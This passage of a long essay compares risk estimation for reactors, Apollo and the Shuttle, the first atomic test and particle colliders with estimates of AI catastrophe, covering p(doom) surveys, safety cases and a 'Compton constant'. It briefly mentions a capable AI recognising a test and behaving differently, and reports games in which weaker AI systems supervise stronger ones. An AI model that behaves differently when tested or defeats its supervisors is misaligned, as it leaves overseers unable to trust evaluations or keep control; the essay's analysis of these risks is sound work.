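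Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 assumes that the two pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten is a common-cause failure, in which something disables both pumps, such as a mechanic fitting the wrong seal to each. The chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the chance of the whole accident more than quadruples. Wellock mentions a real common-cause failure at a West German reactor, where a single defect disabled the relays meant to shut the reactor down.

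Leaving out a branch is worse, because an accident that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. The commission's 1975 study conceded that there was no way to prove it had covered every possible accident sequence, but judged it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

### Reactor estimates and the accidents since

Before that study, estimates of reactor risk varied widely. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and settled on about a 1 in a million chance of a major accident per reactor per year. In the 1960s a contractor with little data could say only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A rival estimate put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff calculated that, at the higher end of that range, a reactor running since the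 age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

Estimates from the companies that built reactors were no more reliable. General Electric claimed the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed were less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the commission's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* raises the same concern about AI companies in nearly the same words.

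Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that tried to produce a better estimate. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of some $4 million. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, roughly 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had informally assumed. The team also found that the main danger came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while most experts had been worrying about the sudden rupture of a very large component.

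The study's summary was far more reassuring than its calculations justified. It said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible and criticised the summary for ignoring the uncertainty. The commission partly withdrew its support for the study in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island in the same year bore out the study's warnings about the plant's weak points.

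The accident record since then allows a rough check of the predicted rate. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Two of the three happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the early rate was ten times the prediction.

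Three accidents are few to estimate a rate from. Even if 1 in 20,000 had been correct everywhere, there would have been about a 4% chance of seeing three or more by then. The study also covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a different, Soviet design. On the other hand, three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting melted cores instead of accidents gives 1 in 3,000. The prediction was probably too low, but people can reasonably disagree about how much. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study's figures, allowed that they might be too optimistic by a factor of just under four at most. The accident rate across the world's reactors has since exceeded the prediction by slightly more than that factor.

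Benjamin and colleagues' explanation of the gap matters more than its size. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to see what was happening, a problem Rasmussen's study had not included. At Chernobyl, people took dangerous actions of a kind no risk analysis then covered. Only Fukushima came from a risk that analysts already recognised. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is very close to what Rasmussen's team predicted, so most of the team's error came from accidents it had not considered.

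### Apollo and the Shuttle

NASA tried the same kind of calculation for the Moon landings. Haggai Cohen, the agency's deputy chief engineer in the Apollo years, recalled that a General Electric study put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back at less than 5%. By his account, NASA's administrator feared that publishing the figure could do irreparable harm and ended the work. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones cites another Apollo estimate, that 30 astronauts would die for every 3 who came home.

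The results were far better than these estimates predicted. NASA attempted seven landings and achieved six, and every astronaut who set out for the Moon returned, although three others had died in a fire on the launch pad. If each attempt had really had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million. But the engineers kept changing the spacecraft, and Jones credits the success partly to their fear of failure, which made them cautious about the design and obsessive about its details. A forecast of disaster can turn out wrong because it helped to prevent the disaster.

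NASA concluded that careful design made risk figures unnecessary, and built the Shuttle on that basis. Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of both Shuttle disasters. That seems too simple, because Congress and the White House were also pressing NASA for a cheap vehicle that flew often. But the decision did leave NASA without data that could have settled an argument about the Shuttle's safety.

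Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The estimates for the main engine alone were just as scattered:

- 1 in 100,000, according to NASA's management
- 1 in 10,000, according to engineers at the manufacturer
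- 1 in 300, according to NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre
- 1 or 2 in 100, according to an independent engineer who consulted for NASA

NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 was based on very little evidence. The agency had treated its safety target as an estimate of actual safety. In March 1986, five weeks after Challenger broke up and killed seven people, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, still defended the figure before Congress. He said it came from engineering judgement, since NASA lacked the statistics, and added, "that is our design objective".

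Managers also misread the warnings they did get. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. The worst erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage. Such a bridge has no safety factor, he argued, because the design has already failed.

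The engineers were too optimistic as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) reassessed the programme using a risk model built on what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying. Benjamin and colleagues report that, under this model, the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. The risk had hardly fallen by the time Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. At 1 in 12 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would happen only about one time in eight, so NASA had been lucky and had taken those flights as evidence that the risk was low.

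Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed probabilistic assessment would have shown at the time. That is a serious error, but the managers' figure was off by a factor of about 8,000.

They found a similar gap for other rockets by comparing early failures with later ones. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which was built in a hurry, the total risk at the start was about ten times the risk that engineers understood. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. The Delta had hardly any gap because its builders started from an older rocket, the Thor, whose faults had already been exposed when five of its first ten launches failed. AI companies are building something new quickly. If AI resembles an early rocket, its developers should expect any risk they calculate to be several times too low.

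### What testing can confirm

Testing can settle such arguments when failures are common, since a machine that fails once in 100 runs will soon fail in testing. It cannot confirm a very low failure rate, because n successes in a row show only that the rate is probably not much higher than 1 in n.

If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, engineers must test long enough that a system with a rate of *r* or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−*rT*) to 0.05 gives *T* of about 3/*r*. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 1 in a billion per hour, so the test would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than three centuries.

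In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA drew this conclusion for the software that controls aircraft, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London. Littlewood and Strigini added, as a rule of thumb, that someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it about even odds of lasting that long again.

Butler and Finelli also considered a way round the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. Engineers could then multiply the failure rates, as in the example of the two pumps, but only if the versions failed independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program in the 1980s, the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

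So aviation regulators accept software developed under a standard called DO-178C instead of asking for its failure rate. For software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the standard sets 71 objectives. Developers must write down what the program should do, trace every piece of code to one of those requirements, and run tests that exercise each condition in each decision the program makes. This doesn't prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, but regulators trust the process because software written this way has a good record.

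An AI developer who wanted to follow aviation's example would run into trouble quickly. No one can trace any of the numbers inside a trained model to a requirement. Developers can at least test more than aircraft makers can, because a popular AI service handles enormous numbers of requests, so they can measure how often it makes fairly rare mistakes. But such a measurement carries over to the future only if the future resembles the tests, and nobody can run trials of a superintelligence that does not exist. (A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently, which no pump has ever done.)

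### What AI researchers say when asked

There is no accident record or fault tree for AI catastrophe, so people who want a figure have mostly asked experts for one. Researchers use the term p(doom) for the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

The 10% in the aircraft-boarding essay came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Different people got different questions, so only 162 answered the one behind the 10%. Half of those, about 80 people, put the chance at 10% or more, so "half of AI researchers" overstates the result.

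Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with a much larger group. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, and the medians were the same, so the earlier survey's small sample was not the main problem. Nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered, and people who worry about AI may be more or less likely than others to respond.

The wording of the question also led to inconsistent estimates. Researchers who were asked whether future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, gave a median probability of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome only where the cause was a human failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers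 who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

The format of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked American college graduates for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others, who answered on a scale of odds with examples of rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The respondents were not experts, but the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than the estimates in the 1980s dispute over the Shuttle.

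In 2022 the institute also brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and had them argue for months. Neither group persuaded the other much, and at the end the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Prominent individuals disagree by far more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about misalignment, has put it above 95%. These figures don't all describe the same event, and people may have in mind a decade, a century, or no date at all.

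LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, a wider gap than the one between NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of Shuttle failure. The Shuttle's flight record, including two accidents that killed their crews, settled the dispute at NASA. AI researchers can't settle theirs the same way because nobody would survive an extinction to check the estimates.

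### Reference classes for something new

Rocket engineers face a smaller version of this difficulty with vehicles that are still only concepts. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding found probabilistic risk assessment too cumbersome for such vehicles and based their predictions on databases of past rocket failures.

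AI has no such database, but Freitas-Groff tried to assemble the closest equivalents in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Freitas-Groff asked how often events roughly similar to the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) have ended in extinction. Superhuman AGI here means a system that outperforms people in every area.

One reference class is species that met a much cleverer newcomer, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their habitats. In the worst example, 67% of the species went extinct, and the weighted average for the class was about 7%. Another class is recognised threats to humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological warfare. Its average was about 0.005% over fifty years. Switching between the two classes changes the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000.

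A third class contains earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None of them has wiped out humanity, but a record of zero disasters does not imply a probability of zero, so Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction, which roughly amounts to adding half a disaster and half a non-disaster to the record. With seven threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/8, or about 6%. With 80, it is about 0.6%. Most of the result therefore depends on how many past inventions one counts as threatening and on the half-disaster that the correction adds.

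The estimated chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the reference classes. Critics call such exercises "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a person must believe to reach a given figure. For example, people who expect a high risk must give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the range is too wide to determine whether AI meets a threshold of 2%.

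### Whether to use such numbers at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They would trust a probability based on a long record of similar events, as an insurer's is, or on a well-tested theory, which is how astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike larger than any in recorded history. There is no such record or theory for extinction from AI, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a percentage makes it look far more exact than it is.

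They think good forecasters have this problem too. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that get answers, such as who will win an election, and it takes a great many answers to distinguish someone who is right about 1% risks from someone who is right about 0.1% risks. Skill at predicting elections may not be evidence of skill at predicting an event that can happen only once.

The history of the Shuttle supports them. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was a judgement, and it did harm because people treated it as a measurement. But the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also partly a judgement, and a manager who rejected both as unscientific would have rejected the one that might have saved the crew.

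Critics usually reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that refusing to name a number does not make the risk small. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked people to imagine that an advanced alien civilisation sends a message to say it will arrive within a few decades. Nobody would have a past record or a theory from which to calculate the danger, but carrying on as usual would still be very strange.

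Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Better security against cyberattacks would presumably qualify. This standard leaves out the policies people fight over, such as a ban on superintelligence, which would be very costly if the risk were negligible and well worth having if it were 10%. A government that rejects the ban because nobody knows the risk has still acted as if the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that tight restrictions on AI could increase the danger, which is itself a judgement about probabilities that no accident record supports.

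Their argument is strongest against false precision. A law that permitted a model with a 2% risk of catastrophe and forbade one with a 3% risk would be silly, since no one can tell the two apart. But their argument also weakens the permissive argument, perhaps more than they intended. If nobody knows even roughly how likely an AI catastrophe is, then the premise that people know the risk they are accepting is false, and the comparison with a rocket launch fails whatever the benefits.

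The best defense of the comparison is that Apollo's managers didn't know their probability of failure either. They had an estimate but refused to believe it, and few people now call them irrational for launching anyway. But they did know that the most they could lose on any one flight was three volunteer astronauts and a very expensive vehicle. A person can sensibly accept a risk of unknown probability when the worst outcome is limited. The larger the worst outcome, the more the decision depends on knowing the probability, and nobody can supply that probability for AI.

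Estimates of AI risk, like those for Apollo, also depend on how people respond to the risk. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% may mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after allowing for the laws and research that a few scares will probably prompt. The two could differ a great deal, and people rarely say which one they mean.

### Bringing the engineers' methods to AI

Some researchers would rather adapt the engineers' methods to AI than debate surveys. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI. An assessor lists the features of a system that could contribute to harm, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. The assessor then traces the steps by which each feature could lead to damage in the wider world, assigns each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence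 and assumptions behind each choice.

Splitting the estimate into steps improves on a single number from a survey, because a critic can see which step to dispute. Rasmussen's study eventually proved useful in a similar way, as people kept using its list of weak points after they stopped relying on its total. But reactor analysts start from the failure rates of real pumps, while an AI assessor has to supply most of the likelihoods by judgement. The result of multiplying them is therefore still a judgement rather than a measurement.

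In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues tested one way to narrow this gap. They gave experts the results of AI systems on a standard set of hacking exercises and asked them to estimate probabilities for a cyberattack scenario. The researchers thought the approach was promising but needed work. It will probably succeed sooner for crimes people already commit, because there are past cases to compare with, than for an AI system escaping human control.

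Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered in 2024 whether AI companies should adopt risk thresholds like those in nuclear power. A company could, for example, limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. In principle, they preferred such thresholds to the usual practice of grading a model's capabilities, because people care about harm. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for companies to base release decisions directly on them. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then decide mainly by testing for those capabilities. They also thought regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the thresholds.

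A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer has to make it. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a safety case for an AI system could argue, for instance, that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted even though it could cause one. The first argument is by far the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as systems become more capable.

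Safety cases move the burden of proof to the company, which seems right when nobody else knows the system as well. They also make it easy for the company to argue for a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. NASA's managers had also taken past flights as evidence that the seals on the Shuttle's boosters were safe.

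In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training, the training of the most capable new models. This timing makes sense if a model could be dangerous before its release, but the developer would have to argue that a system is safe before it exists, when its abilities can only be predicted. The developer could describe its precautions and the results it expects, and an outside reviewer would have to check that it had not presented its design objective as its estimate, as NASA did.

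## The first atomic test and the chance of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicists planning the American atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. No such bomb had ever exploded, so they had no accident record. They couldn't safely run a trial either, so they had to calculate the answer and decide how far to trust it. This case is probably the closest precedent for the debate over AI, because the possible loss was human extinction.

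### Why air does not burn

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley in July 1942. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was interested in using an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that he also raised the fear that a bomb would start fusion in the air.

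Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so at ordinary temperatures those in the air never touch. In hot enough air, some would collide hard enough to fuse. If the energy they released heated the surrounding air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the reaction would spread by itself, as a flame spreads through gas. The physicists worried mostly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere.

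But hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

In a secret 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the rates at which heated air would gain and lose energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that every reaction would release the largest amount of energy available. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell below three at around 100 billion degrees.

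To sustain a reaction at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across. They calculated that this would take about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all of it reacted and no energy was wasted. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) reached the same conclusion by comparing the bomb with the stars. The air or water around an atomic bomb reaches only about a million degrees, because the bomb's inert parts absorb much of the heat. The centre of the sun is about 20 times hotter, and even there carbon would take several million years to burn up. Stars stay hot because their radiation escapes very slowly, while a small patch of hot air or water cools almost at once. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, so if they burned easily, the stars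 would already have consumed them. Bethe treated the comparison only as supporting evidence, since estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depend on theory.

### What the physicists knew before the test

The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945, before either of these publications. Häggström writes as though the 1946 report came first and the project went ahead despite the doubts in it. The physicists had earlier calculations, but these are poorly documented.

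Wiescher and Langanke report that Bethe's estimates before the test indicated that the air would be neither hot nor dense enough to ignite. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and the two concluded that they needed experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Wiescher and Langanke date this visit to summer 1942, while Nautilus dates it to July 1943. The earlier date fits better with the Berkeley meeting. Nobody made the key measurements until the 1950s.

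Teller later credited Konopinski with proving that a fusion reaction could not spread through the air or the sea. Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which retells Teller's account, places the proof between the founding of Los Alamos in 1943 and the bombing of Hiroshima. Konopinski and Teller also reportedly wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. So the 1946 argument probably existed in some form before Trinity, but without measurements to support it.

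People's confidence that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere varied. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the danger had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Before Trinity, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. When the flash came, the chemist James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

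Physicists kept checking after the war. In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, but did not tell the young scientists who used it what the data was for. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than assumed in the 1946 report. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

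### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number comes from a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959, 14 years after the test. Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was "slightly less", so the work continued. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the passage. Some retellings, including Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

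When another physicist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In a later interview, reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations.

Bethe was almost certainly right that nobody had calculated a probability of three in a million. The 1946 report contains a ratio of energy losses to gains, not a probability. If the physics is correct, the air won't ignite at any ratio above one, so a safety factor of three doesn't mean a one in three chance of disaster.

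Compton may still have named a limit. AI Impacts points out that he lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it. A limit also makes sense if he meant how much doubt about the physics he would tolerate.

Multiplying Compton's limit by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion gives about 7,000 expected deaths. This is about 70 million times the expected casualties that American rules now allow for a rocket launch. But the risk to any one person would have been only three times the launch limit for an individual bystander. A limit that looks fairly careful for one person therefore looks reckless when everybody is exposed to the risk. Compton chose it while fearing that Germany might build the bomb first, and he would presumably have wanted a stricter limit in peacetime.

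### Particle colliders and a far stricter limit

In 1999, news reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the planet. One fear was that colliding heavy nuclei would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The laboratory asked a committee of physicists to review the danger. Wit Busza and his colleagues on the committee thought that theory alone was enough to rule strangelets out. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From this they calculated that the probability of catastrophe was at most between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. (AI Impacts translates the first of these, 10⁻⁵, into words as one in ten thousand, which is a slip.)

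Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate what they called a "safe and stringent" upper bound on the risk, 2 in 100 million. Evidence from the stars has an advantage over evidence from the Earth's survival, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that these bounds were not very reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. If the collider were certain to kill 120 members of the public, through radiation for example, nobody would let it run. By the same arithmetic, the weakest of the Busza bounds allows 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates, and Busza's group relied mainly on theory. But their first draft had described the bounds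 as "a comfortable margin of error". In the final version they said they weren't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

Kent started from the limits that regulators already apply to radiation and concluded that the risk of extinction should be no more than one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, counting only people now alive. If future generations count too, he put the limit at 10⁻²². His first figure is billions of times stricter than Compton's limit. It is only about 12 times stricter than the 1 in 80 trillion that the launch rule implies for an accident killing everyone, although he derived it from a different industry's rules.

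Kent also wanted scientists to agree on a limit on risk well before anyone plans a dangerous experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment. This procedure is easier to adopt than his numbers. AI companies that set their own limits while building the next model do the opposite.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Probably no calculation could show that a risk is as low as Kent requires. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's newer and more powerful machine, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

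Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the Large Hadron Collider as a test case for this problem. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability if the expert's argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could be a poor fit for the problem, or somebody could have made an arithmetical error. The total risk therefore has two parts:

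total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at Compton's three in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or ten in a million, so the total is about 13 in a million. With the population of 1945, the expected deaths rise from 7,000 to about 30,000. The table varies these illustrative numbers.

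| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 13 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |
| 3 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 103 in a million |

The second row represents Bethe's position. Even if the physicists' calculations rule out ignition, someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they made an error should still see some risk. Calculating the first number more precisely then hardly helps, and the way to lower the total risk is to check the argument.

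A second argument helps most. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's three authors, suggests in *Don’t Worry* that several independent bounds may be the only reliable way to show that something is safe. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Bethe's comparison with the stars is partly a second argument of this kind, though the same gap in nuclear theory could have undermined both arguments, like a common-cause failure in a reactor.

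Los Alamos later got an important fusion calculation badly wrong. In 1954 its designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted too. The error shows that excellent physicists could overlook a large effect, though it is weak evidence about the chance of igniting the air, which depends on different reactions.

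The 1 in 100 figure is harder to justify than the 1 in 1,000 figure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and an error can overstate the danger, as it did when the 1946 report overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses. *Probing the Improbable* gives a reason to distrust very small probability estimates, but its argument can't be used to calculate better ones.

### A Compton constant for AI

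In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent critic of the race to build superintelligence, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. He wanted them to give a percentage rather than just say they felt good about their precautions. He named the constant after a calculation that Bethe said nobody had made.

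Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tried to show how part of such a calculation might work. They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for flaws hidden in computer code. They then estimated how often the supervisor would succeed against a much stronger opponent, with a lead equivalent to winning about ten in eleven games of chess. The estimated success rate ranged from about 9% to 52%, depending on the game. Tegmark himself estimated the Compton constant at above 90%.

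The games are useful because they provide measurements, which p(doom) surveys lack. But getting from a failed supervisor in a game to the loss of control over the world takes several more steps, and nobody has a theory that connects them. An argument with so many untested steps has a fair chance of being flawed. Allowing for that chance lowers very high estimates of risk, just as it raises very low ones. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 2, and the risk would be only 1% if the argument were flawed, an estimate of 90% falls to about 45%.

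Allowing for a flawed argument would affect a reassuring calculation from an AI company much more. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million chance that its next model causes human extinction, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk of extinction is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about 500 in a million. Almost none of that comes from the company's figure, so a regulator should spend its time examining the argument.

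Häggström compares the bomb with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He finds this eerily similar to the 1946 report, which ended with a call for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

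The two statements are similar, but the comparison is weaker because the physicists wrote theirs after Trinity, when they were also thinking about much larger bombs. The evidence was also quite different. The physicists had an argument that covered every temperature a bomb could produce, while OpenAI's conclusion depended on tests of one model. Even if a model fails in a test, someone might later get it to succeed.

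### Calculating without a settled theory

The biggest difference between the two cases is that the bomb physicists had a theory to calculate from. Bethe said the calculation did not go very far beyond existing knowledge, because the nuclei around a bomb move more slowly than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. He was extrapolating from higher energies to lower ones, where standard quantum mechanics had always worked, and he warned that higher energies would certainly bring new phenomena. AI developers have to extrapolate upward, from tests of today's systems to the behavior of more capable ones, and they have no equivalent of quantum mechanics to guide them.

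Physicists had good theory but still relied too much on familiar conditions. Sandberg describes a 1940 Scientific American article, *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, which said a uranium chain reaction would fizzle out because it had done so in a French experiment. The experiment was sound, but engineers later slowed the neutrons to make reactors work and used other materials to make bombs. Developers are trying hard to make AI reliable, so Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that it is too unreliable to be dangerous.

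Unlike uranium, the atmosphere can't be redesigned, but the bombs could change. Bethe wrote that each improved design would need its own detailed analysis before a test. The same should apply to each new generation of AI.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people make too much of the lack of objective probabilities for AI risk. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgements, and doing nothing is also a decision. This is a good reply to people who would ignore the risk until somebody measures it. It doesn't help a developer who wants to show that the risk is as small as Compton's limit, since rough judgements can't distinguish three in a million from three in a thousand.

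In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create deadly new germs, but they had no theory for calculating the risk. AI Impacts recounts that a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues in 1974 to stop certain experiments, and they did. A conference the next year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which regulators relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg later said that the biologists had overestimated the risks but had lacked the data to know it. The pause set research back little because it was short and everyone observed it. AI companies competing across borders would find both conditions harder to meet.

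### Whether the physicists accepted a risk or removed it

Defenders of the permissive argument can say that the Trinity physicists exploded the bomb without proof that it was safe. They lacked the key measurements, and Teller later admitted that they had extrapolated a long way, yet hardly anybody now calls them irrational for it. *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News, 2024) quotes Wiescher as saying that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were". The physicists ran some risk of extinction, if only because they might have made a mistake, and they did not ask the public, which knew nothing about it.

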